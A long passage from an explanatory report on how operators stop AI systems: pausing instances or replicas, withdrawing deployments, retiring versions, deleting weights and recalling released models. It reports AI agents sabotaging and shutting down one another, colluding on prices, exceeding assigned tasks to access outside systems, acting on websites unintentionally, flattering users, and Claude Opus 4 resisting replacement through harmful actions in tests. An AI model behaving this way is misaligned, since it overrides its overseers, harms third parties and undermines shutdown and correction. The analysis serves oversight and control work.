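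Those runs had certain safeguards switched off, so the 21% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The result also suggests a limit to the rule, because a fault in the weights may appear only with a particular kind of task or access. An operator who knows those conditions can stop only the instances that meet them, but one who doesn't has a stronger reason to stop all the instances.

Operators can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. They can replay the task without the suspicious instruction, give the original instruction to a fresh instance, or try the same context with another model. If the behaviour stops when the instruction is removed, the context is the more likely cause, although several trials may be necessary. It often makes sense to pause more instances than seem faulty during the tests and release the healthy ones later, because pausing too few leaves the fault running.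 But pausing too many interrupts useful work, which could be serious if a hospital or a power company depends on it.

### When the fault lies between agents

The rule is less clear when no single agent has an obvious fault. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three instances of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the program on it in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. They treated one another as saboteurs, undid one another's work and left scripts that automatically shut down their rivals' programs.

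Stopping one instance would leave two in conflict. Stopping two would end the conflict, but the language would then depend on which instance happened to remain. If the operator replaced all three with new instances under the same orders, the conflict would probably start again. The scripts could also keep running after the instances that wrote them had stopped. The operator therefore has to pause the whole group, remove the scripts and replace the three incompatible orders with one. For this kind of fault, the operator has to treat the group and the resource its members share as a single unit.

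The weights still make a difference. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which the instances all agreed to stand down or settle the matter in some other way. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one instance locking the others out or never settled. Every run used the same contradictory orders, so a developer could reasonably blame the older models' weights, while the person running the server could blame the orders. Both can be right, because either better orders or a different model might have prevented the damage. Whichever explanation is used, pausing the whole group interrupts the conflict immediately, while pausing one instance does not.

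Cutting off communication may not be enough either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same goods, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Stopping one seller would let the others continue, and closing the private channel would remove the clearest evidence of the agreement without ending the price matching.

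Sometimes the problem is the number of agents. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. One such program might have been harmless. Stopping some of the agents could have relieved the system if the operator had also stopped their background programs.

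The rule still holds in these cases, but "where the fault lies" can refer to a relation between instances. Instance IDs are also more useful here, since an operator has to find a group's members to pause it.

### Why asking every instance is unreliable

Suppose that M has a fault in its weights and the company tries to stop all 10,000 instances by sending each one a request. If each instance stops when asked with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* instances stop is *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.999, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000045, which is roughly 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of stopping every instance, the company would need each one to fail to stop only about once in a million requests.

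The 10,000 instances run on 200 replicas, each serving 50 instances. If the company shuts down the replicas instead, and each stops with the same probability of 0.999, the chance that all of them stop is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. This is much higher than the chance of a complete stop when instances are shut down individually, but an average of ten instances keep running either way, since 0.2 replicas fail to stop on average. Shutting down replicas does concentrate the failures in very few places. Usually no replica fails, and when one does, the company has to check 200 machines or groups of machines to find it, rather than 10,000 conversations.

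If failures were independent, a second request would raise the chance of stopping all 10,000 instances from 0.00005 to 0.99, because each instance would have only a one-in-a-million chance of continuing after both requests. A second request might work when the network has lost the first. But an instance that received the first request and continued anyway would probably do so again, because it would be the same model with nearly the same context.

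Identical copies break the assumption of independence for a similar reason. Suppose 0.999 is the probability that a particular shutdown message stops an instance with these weights, and every instance responds alike. Then there is a 99.9% chance that all 10,000 stop and a 0.1% chance that none does. The average number left running is still ten, but if the instances were independent, the chance that more than 30 continue would be less than one in ten million.

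Real instances probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic found that agents with the same model and similar instructions often made the same choice when many others were available. When 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories, and the instances of M are serving thousands of different customers. But a mass shutdown would send them all the same message at once, which makes matching responses more likely. The nine runs out of 43 in the Mythos 5 test show that instances with the same weights don't always act alike. This isn't evidence that the instances are independent, since all 43 could have had the same underlying tendency.

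Stopping replicas can also fail for all of them at once. If the company uses one control program to stop all 200 and that program crashes, all 200 may continue. But this failure doesn't depend on what the model decides to do. Engineers can test the control program in advance, and operators start and stop replicas every day for ordinary reasons. They can also check from outside whether the model is still in the GPUs' memory, and cut the power if it is. This assumes that the instances can't change the control program, so the operator has to run them without permission to change it.

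Stopping a replica is a poor way to stop one instance, however. It would interrupt the other 49 instances on that replica, and the target instance's conversation could continue on any of the remaining 199 replicas. The operator would do better to block that instance's session and revoke its credentials. Like stopping a replica, revocation doesn't require the instance to cooperate, because services refuse requests made with revoked credentials. Revocation works only on credentials the operator knows about, and it works best when tokens are short-lived and each agent has its own credentials.

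An operator still has a reason to ask instances to stop before forcing them to. An agent that cooperates can finish writing a file, report which subagents it has started and release anything it has locked, whereas an abrupt stop might leave a database half changed. The company would first have to refuse new requests. The operator could then give instances a minute to finish and stop the replicas whatever they reply. Withdrawing the whole service also raises other questions, such as how long it should stay closed.

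### Two stops in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to widen a stop several times. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models took actions outside their assigned tasks and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the incident on July 21 and published a longer account in August. Together they give this sequence:

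| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What kept running |
|---|---|---|
| By July 8 | The agents' credentials and a shared software service, which OpenAI rebuilt | Cybersecurity evaluations, which resumed after the repairs |
| From July 19 | Active runs of ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the incident | Customer products |
| Announced July 28 | The internal research model most responsible, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and restricted from research access | Customer products |
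| As of August 26 | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results | Customer products, and smaller-scale training and evaluations |

The early measures removed particular means of access, but new instances could still be started from the same weights on the same evaluations, and the unauthorised behaviour had returned by July 8. Stopping the active runs on July 19 ended those instances, though anyone with access to the weights could still have started more. Restricting the model prevented this in ordinary research. Encrypted weights still exist, so the model was suspended rather than deleted. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part in the incident, but neither announcement describes a similar quarantine for it.

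OpenAI also credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's servers before the two companies made contact. The target of an intrusion can do this without knowing which model is responsible or where it runs. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and OpenAI was still stopping active evaluation runs on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly.

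After the incident, OpenAI began to write clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff should now pause "the relevant activity" unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule leaves staff to decide whether that activity is one run, the whole evaluation or every use of the model. The events of July suggest that this choice can matter as much as how quickly they act.

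In October 2026, Anthropic instead cut off live web access for all of its internal evaluations, as reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended, for example by submitting a sensitive form. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal. The headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) presents the cut as lasting until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

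The suspension withdrew one permission, live web access, from every instance in these evaluations. Claude could still be run, and evaluations that didn't need the live web could continue. If the tendency toward unintended actions lies in the weights, every instance still has it, but instances in these evaluations can no longer act on it on outside websites. The suspension seems proportionate, since the incidents were minor and depended on a live connection. It did not cover Claude's internal use at the company, although some of the unintended actions had happened there.

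## Withdrawing a deployment or retiring a version

When Anthropic cut off web access in its evaluations, Claude stayed the same for its customers. If the risk comes from what customers can do with a model, the company has to restrict the service itself. The most drastic way is to withdraw a deployment, which means ending access to the model through one app, API or cloud service.

If the company that runs M withdraws only its own service, its two cloud partners can keep selling M. The company also still has M's stored weights, so its engineers can keep running M on test problems, and it could reopen the service later the same day.

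Any withdrawal needs a rule for work in progress. The company can refuse new conversations but let existing ones finish, or it can refuse every request, including the next step of an agent run already under way. Refusing everything is faster but may leave jobs half done, and customers who had no warning may have no other model ready.

### From blocking a user to taking a model down

A company often has milder options than withdrawal. O’Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed a range of restrictions that a developer can impose when a model proves dangerous after release. They sorted these into five classes, from limits on particular users to a complete shutdown:

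| Class of correction | Examples | What customers keep |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block a person or group, or admit only approved users | The full service, for those who still have access |
| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts per hour, users or applications | The same model, but less use of it |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs, shorten the context or stop customers from fine-tuning | The model without some of its abilities |
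| Use case restrictions | Prohibit high-stakes uses or limit access to tools such as a web browser | The model for other purposes |
| Model shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut the power or destroy the model | Possibly an older model, if the developer still offers one |

A developer can combine these measures. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a company lets customers send many more prompts per hour, which makes it practical to build agents on its model. Political groups then use such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical uses, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit again months later, after identifying the people responsible.

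The argument for milder options is that a full shutdown can break customers' products and, in some industries, could cause deaths. A developer whose only option was a full shutdown might wait too long to use it. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend preparing fallback systems for customers in advance and deciding which restrictions should start automatically.

However, the model shutdown class is too broad to serve as an instruction. Removing M from the market would end public access but leave internal use possible. Cutting the power in one data centre would stop only the replicas there, and destroying the model would require finding every copy. A company could do any one of these and report that it had shut M down. O'Brien and colleagues separately list a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it, which governs how long a shutdown lasts. They limit the framework to models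 whose developer controls access, because most of these restrictions cannot be enforced once people can download the weights.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after the US government issued an order about some of them. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

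Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing an administration official, that the government first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. When this failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter on June 12 that put both models under export controls. Anthropic would need a licence to provide them anywhere outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it.

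Anthropic described the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the order to bar every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company disagreed with the decision but removed access for all users worldwide.

#### Why the order reached everyone

Anthropic later said that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through other companies' products, and it probably knew even less about the people using those.

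An imperfect check would not have solved the problem. Suppose M has a million users, 200,000 of them foreign nationals, and the company builds a check that blocks 99% of the foreign nationals. The other 2,000 would still have access, and each could count as a violation. In his letter, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report that Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A company in this position has a strong reason to block all one million users.

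It is less clear that the law required so much. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguished three things that an export control on a model might cover:

- **The weights.** Customers who use a model through an API never receive its weights, so this control would hardly affect them. It would mainly affect foreign employees who can reach the weights.
- **Dangerous outputs.** The company might be able to comply by filtering replies, if its filters work well enough.
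- **Any access to the running model.** This would cover every foreign user, including those who ask harmless questions.

Anthropic's account of the order fits the last reading, which also has the most doubtful legal basis. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access.

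The government may also have wanted the worldwide cut-off. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to say that the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. If so, the order's wording, which on its face let Americans keep their access, reflected the Commerce Department's legal power more than the result it wanted.

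#### When access ended

Reports give different times and dates for the cut-off, partly because they describe different events. These are the best-documented times on June 12, converted to US Eastern Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic received the order |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announced the suspension |
| 9:01 pm | A user still had Fable 5 in Anthropic's app and its coding tool |
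| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud business posted that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access |
| 9:57 pm | A test request to Anthropic's API succeeded |
| 9:59 pm | The next test request failed |

IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the status announcement, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the Amazon notice. For the tests, Willison (2026) wrote a short program that sent a greeting to Fable 5 about once a minute until it stopped answering. The tests show that the API worked for more than an hour after the announcement, and for at least four hours and 36 minutes after Anthropic received the order. They cover one customer's account, so access may have ended earlier or later for others.

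Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported a much shorter time. A source familiar with Anthropic claimed that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model. If the 90 minutes began with the letter at 5:21 pm, they ended at 6:51 pm, about three hours before Willison lost access. But Nolan doesn't state when they began, and mentions the deadline before discussing the Commerce Department's order, so it may have been part of the government's earlier, informal request. Anthropic's public statements mention no 90-minute deadline.

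The difference in dates is easier to explain. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) places the suspension a day after the June 12 order, but Chatham House is in London, where it was already 2:59 am on June 13 when Willison's first request failed.

#### What remained available

Anthropic's other models were unaffected. The error message Willison received recommended Claude Opus 4.8. GitHub (2026), which offers Claude in its coding assistant Copilot, told customers they could still use Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. For most customers, then, the suspension meant moving to a weaker model.

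Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, also remained in use. Anthropic had restricted it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, the government's order did not explicitly mention this model. The security firm Dragos confirmed that it still had access, as did the network company Cisco, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, learned that it could not have access after all. Anthropic did not explain how it had decided which organisations to allow.

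If the government was concerned about hacking ability in general, its order naming two products left out a third that also had it, Mythos Preview. The government may have done this deliberately, since Mythos Preview was older and had few users. Readers can't tell from an order that names products why another was left out.

#### Cloud partners, internal use and running jobs

The suspension extended to Anthropic's partners. Model developers cannot access the accounts that run their models on Amazon Bedrock, so Anthropic had to ask Amazon to act. Amazon's notice covered all users in all regions. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot on June 12. Anthropic's June 30 announcement promised to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so customers of all three had evidently lost it. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) records that the workspace company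 Notion, which had built Fable 5 into its own product, disabled it on June 13. Each company between Anthropic and the user had to remove the model from its own product or pass on an error.

Much less is public about use inside Anthropic. The order barred foreign employees from using the models, and a letter of June 26 allowed them to use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's two announcements describe removing access for "all users" and "all our customers", but the company doesn't say in either one whether its American employees kept using the models for everyday work.

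The models probably kept running somewhere. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report and measured how well it worked. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Some of this work could have used saved conversations. But a thorough test of a safeguard needs new attempts to get past it while the model is answering, so it would have been hard to repair Fable 5 for release without running it.

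Anthropic's announcements also leave out what happened to jobs already running. The State of AI, an industry publication, reported that running sessions ended in errors and that new requests went to a weaker model. Willison's log only partly supports this. It shows a new API request failing with advice to use Opus 4.8, rather than being redirected there automatically, though Anthropic's app may have behaved differently. Willison's program sent separate short messages, so the log can't show whether Anthropic let replies already in progress finish.

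For a long agent run, that probably made little difference, because the request for the next step would fail anyway. The customer could still give the transcript to Opus 4.8, and any program the agent had started on the customer's computer could keep running.

#### How access came back

Organisations on a list attached to the June 26 letter regained access first. The Commerce Department allowed them, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could apply this rule much more easily than one based on nationality, because a company knows which organisation holds an account even when it knows little about each person using it. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, the government had moved to an approved list, though Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time.

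The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services on July 1, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a successful test on Amazon's service that day. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry customers regained access soon afterwards, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The return of Mythos 5 is less clear. Anthropic announced on July 1 that access was restored, but on June 30 it was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

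The order was therefore in force for 18 days, and the public went without Fable 5 for about 19. Axios says the dispute lasted 20 days, which is correct if the count includes both June 12 and July 1.

#### Whether the stop matched the fault

A stop should cover whatever shares the fault, but the government and Anthropic disagreed about what the fault was. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had, and that every model it tested, including Opus 4.8, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout. If the danger was what Amazon had obtained from Fable 5, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to reduce it.

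The government was worried about more than those few vulnerabilities. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards might let users reach some of those abilities, which Opus 4.8 lacks. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed none of those abilities and that no one had found a general way past the safeguards. But according to the US official quoted by Axios, government experts judged the company's first repairs inadequate and asked for more.

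Either way, the repair suggests that the fault was in the deployment. From what Anthropic has described, the main change was the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic could in principle have closed only the affected functions while it built the classifier, which would have been a capability restriction. That restriction would not have satisfied an order against all foreign access, however well the classifier worked.

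Anthropic had made a narrower correction shortly before. Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* reported that Anthropic had revoked one global telecom company's access to Mythos after the government objected to the telecom's alleged links with the Chinese Communist Party. The concern was about a single customer, so Anthropic could act on it without affecting anyone else.

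### When a name and its weights separate

After the suspension, the same products went back on sale. Retirement is the planned, usually permanent end of a version's availability, although a developer may keep the weights, as Anthropic has promised to do. It can be as partial as a suspension, even within one product. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) announced the end of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in most of Copilot but said the model would remain in Copilot's code review. In another notice, GitHub (2026) set September 1 as the end date for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made an exception for individual customers with annual plans.

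Names make withdrawals and retirements harder to follow, since a developer can put new weights behind an old name or sell the same weights under two names. One name can also cover two models at the same time. Since July 1, whenever a safety classifier has blocked a request to Fable 5, Anthropic has notified the user and sent the request to Opus 4.8. What a customer thinks of as a conversation with Fable 5 may therefore contain replies from both models. If Anthropic retired Opus 4.8, it would also have to change the Fable 5 service.

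#### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the standard model in ChatGPT for a long time. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users objected, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, along with GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 (Kim, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Drops Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5*).

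This was a retirement from one product, and other customers kept GPT-4o for longer:

| Where customers used GPT-4o | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's ordinary model menu | Removed it on February 13, 2026 |
| Custom chatbots in business and education accounts | Announced that it would remain until April 3, 2026 |
| The API, as "chatgpt-4o-latest" | Ended access in mid-February 2026 |
| The API, under dated names such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" | Made no change in February |

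GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT in February, but software companies with API accounts could still send requests to a model called GPT-4o. A person who used it only in ChatGPT would reasonably have concluded that it was gone, while a company using the API might not have noticed any change.

But they may not have been using the same weights. OpenAI used the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" for whichever GPT-4o model ChatGPT was running, and updated that model several times. The dated names refer to fixed versions, the last from November 2024. Someone who missed the GPT-4o from ChatGPT and turned to the API after February would probably have found an earlier version. They would also have lacked ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, unless they supplied the text themselves.

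There was a similar gap with GPT-5, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT on the same day. According to Kim, its partner GitHub removed GPT-5 from Copilot on February 17, so Copilot customers could use it for four days after ChatGPT users had lost it. Anyone who checked only OpenAI's own app on February 14 would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 was no longer in use.

#### Whether "the system" was shut down

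GPT-4o is another example of a name that stayed in use after the weights behind it were withdrawn. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and soon found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Within days, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The menu showed the name GPT-4o throughout, and ChatGPT stayed available.

Anyone concerned about the flattery would say that OpenAI had shut down the faulty system, because the behaviour had come with the April update and customers could no longer reach the updated weights. An order would only have needed to name the update. An order to "shut down GPT-4o" would have been too broad, since it would also have removed the earlier version that OpenAI used as the remedy.

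Replacing a version removes a fault only if the new version lacks it. Developers often make a new version by training an old one further, and the new weights may keep the old problem. Suppose the company finds that M helps people write malware and replaces it with a new version under the same name. The old weights no longer answer customers, but the unchanged name doesn't show whether the new weights have the same problem. The company can't claim to have stopped the dangerous behaviour until it has tested them.

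In the reverse case, the name disappears but the weights remain in use. If the company renamed M to N and changed nothing else, hardly anyone would call this a shutdown. Moving M from a public app to a restricted API is harder to classify. If the problem was that children were using the app, or that its settings encouraged people to depend on it, closing the app might solve it, even if professional programmers could still use the same weights through the API. If the problem was in the weights, those programmers would still be exposed to it.

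Neither the name nor the weights always determine what has to stop, because that depends on where the fault lies. If the fault is in the weights, the company has to stop using them under every name. A name is useful only for finding the weights or the service at fault, and a dated name is better than a product name for finding weights.

Even with a dated name, outsiders generally can't check which weights a provider has loaded, because they see only the replies. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it had become worse. That impression could have come from new weights, the stricter classifier, replies supplied by Opus 4.8, or chance and changed expectations. A developer can check which weights are loaded by computing a hash of the file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. A regulator would need access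 to the provider's machines to do the same.

A hash would also miss a compressed copy of M, which behaves almost identically but has a different file. To confirm that it had withdrawn M, the company would therefore need a list linking each product name to its weights, including compressed copies, and to every partner that served them. It could then test each service from outside, as Willison did, and record when the last one stopped responding.

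## Deleting or recalling every copy of the weights

After shutting down all of M's services, the company can reopen them as long as it has the weights. To rule that out, it has to erase every copy, including those on other people's machines.

### Where the copies are

The earlier count for M came to 206 copies: six stored files and 200 loaded replicas. A real inventory would probably be longer, because engineers copy weights for many reasons besides serving customers:

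- A serving machine loses the weights in its GPU memory when the power goes off, but it may also have them on a local disk so that it can restart quickly.
- During training, engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, so that a crash doesn't cost them the whole run.
- Backup software copies files to other buildings, and those copies can remain after someone deletes the original.
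- Cloud partners keep the weights in their own data centres.
- Outside testers often work through an API, but a team that studies a model's inner workings may need the weights themselves.

Checkpoints are easy to overlook because no customer has used them. Suppose training M took 100 days, and the company erases the finished weights but forgets a checkpoint from day 95. Anyone with that file, the training data and the code could produce something very close to M in five more days on the same hardware.

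An extra copy doesn't take up much room either. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest in the world, with about 2.8 trillion weights. According to AMD (2026), which makes chips that can run it, the weights take up 1.56 terabytes. They would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

### Why deletion is hard to verify

Statement 41 of an Australian government standard for AI systems in public agencies covers shutdown. It requires agencies to wipe the servers, storage devices and network components they used for the system, end any cloud services and make sure no data remains there, and keep records for later audits. An auditor could compare those records with the agency's list of machines, but would not find a copy of the weights that an employee had saved to a drive missing from the list.

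Proving that a company has a file is much easier than proving that it doesn't. An auditor who has a copy of M can pick a random number and ask the company to compute a hash from the number and the weights together. Only someone with the weights can give the right answer. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the company deleted them, since a company with a hidden copy could give one on purpose. To check that the weights are gone, the auditor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as access logs, staff interviews and observing the deletion.

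Encryption can make deletion easier. If the company encrypts every stored copy with the same key, destroying the key makes them all useless, including forgotten backups. The auditor can then concentrate on the key. But a replica needs the decrypted weights to answer, so somebody with access to the serving machines might have saved them in readable form, and somebody might also have copied the key. The research model that OpenAI encrypted after the Hugging Face incident would count as deleted only if the company destroyed every copy of the key.

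### Whether to delete the weights at all

The argument for deletion is that a stored model can always be run again. The managers who stopped it may leave, another firm may buy the company, or a government may demand the weights. An intruder also needs only one copy, and each stored copy is another one to steal. A theft would leave the company in much the same position as a public release. Meta faced this problem in 2023, when the weights of one of its language models began to spread online. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Meta first fought to take the copies down, then a few months later released the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

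However, deletion doesn't remove copies that were stolen earlier, or the knowledge of how to make the model. If M's company keeps the training data and code, it can train a similar model. Deletion therefore doesn't prevent a restart, but it makes one slow and expensive when it previously took minutes.

One reason to keep the weights is that investigators may need to run M again to find out why it misbehaved, which they can't do with logs alone. A company that fears blame might even welcome a deletion order because it would destroy the best evidence against the company. The stop may also turn out to be a mistake, or the problem behind it may be easy to fix. Anthropic could bring back Fable 5 after the June 2026 suspension only because it still had the weights. OpenAI likewise needed the earlier version of GPT-4o to replace the one that flattered its users. Some customers have built products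 on a particular version or prefer it. Nobody knows whether models have interests that matter morally, but if they do, deletion might also harm the model irreversibly.

These arguments can be partly reconciled. Deletion is mostly meant to keep the weights from people who shouldn't have them, and preservation requires only that authorised people can get them when necessary. A company could encrypt M and divide the key among five people in different organisations, so that any three of them could unlock it together. This would allow an investigation and make theft much harder, though three keyholders could still collude or a court could compel them to unlock it. If that risk is too high, it makes more sense to delete M after the investigation than at the start.

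### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models deployed for "significant internal use moving forward". It doesn't cover experimental models that never reach this level of use, and it doesn't mention training checkpoints.

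Anthropic has promised to store the models, not to keep them running. It explained that the cost of offering models to the public grows roughly in proportion to the number offered, whereas preserving the weights is cheap. Kimi K3's weights, for example, fit on one hard drive, but AMD's setup for running a single replica uses eight data-centre GPUs.

Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models and named no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. If it found a serious fault in a released model, it could close every service and lock the weights away, but deleting them would break that promise. A "shutdown" of one of these models can therefore be at most an indefinite suspension, unless Anthropic changes its policy or a law overrides it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, also includes a duty to preserve.

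Anthropic promised to keep the weights of retired models partly in the hope that models will be less likely to resist replacement if retirement is less final. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. The promise could plausibly work on a model that cares about its own survival. But the agents in the theory of corrigibility resist shutdown because they want to finish a task, and storing their weights doesn't let them finish it. Anthropic's announcement included no experiment on whether the promise changes how models behave.

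Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, without committing to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more help to users who had come to value a particular model, and Anthropic took steps to do both.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. It announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that all paying users of its app could still use the model and that others could request API access. After Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its thoughts, Anthropic also gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, to run for at least three months. Anthropic did not promise the same for other models.

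Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promise but criticized its time limit, which ties the models' fate to the company's. He suggested that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights if necessary, until it is safe to release them. That would protect the models better, but an overseer would have another holder to find, and once the weights were released, nobody could delete every copy.

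### Why removing a download page doesn't recall a model

Suppose that a developer releases a model's weights and then changes its mind. Events might go like this:

1. The developer uploads the weights to a hosting site such as Hugging Face.
2. A user downloads them and now has a complete copy, which runs without contacting the developer or the site.
3. The developer removes the page. New visitors can't download the model there, but nothing happens on the user's computer, because removing the page sends no command to it.
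4. The user uploads the copy to another page, perhaps under another name, and other people download it from there.
5. A company loads one of these copies onto its servers and sells access, so that people can use the model without downloading anything.

Some releases have no central page to remove. In April 2024, the French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x22B through a torrent link (Willison, 2024, *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*). With a torrent, people who have the file send pieces of it directly to others who want it. As long as some of those people stayed connected, others could download the 281-gigabyte model without any help from Mistral.

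In the example of M, people downloaded the weights 100,000 times. If the company asked all of them to erase their copies and 99.9% did so, 100 copies would remain, and any one of them would be enough to supply everyone else again. For an even chance that no copy survived, each downloader's chance of keeping the file would have to be only about seven in a million.

The developer can't repair the copies either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the developer of an open-weight model can't make users install an update, whereas the hosts of a closed model can apply a fix for everyone at once. The report still describes removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though determined users will look elsewhere.

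### Two attempts to withdraw released models

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 in April 2024, then deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to run the company's required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

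OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* explains that the company, which sold access to open models, had already put WizardLM-2 on its servers almost as soon as it came out. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mistral model on which Microsoft had based it. Someone trying to enforce the withdrawal by searching OctoAI's list for "WizardLM" could have missed it.

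The model was still easy to find in 2026. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, a page from another user's account, gives instructions for running it, and OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* lists it on a commercial marketplace under Microsoft's name. A listing doesn't prove that a provider is currently answering requests, but anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. The main lasting effect of Microsoft's withdrawal, more than two years later, seems to be that people get the model from somebody else.

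The withdrawal of WizardLM-2 is fairly weak evidence of what hosts could do. Microsoft withdrew the model over a missing test, and nobody had shown it to be unusually dangerous, so hosts had little reason to track down every copy. They might try harder if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but they would start only after the first downloads.

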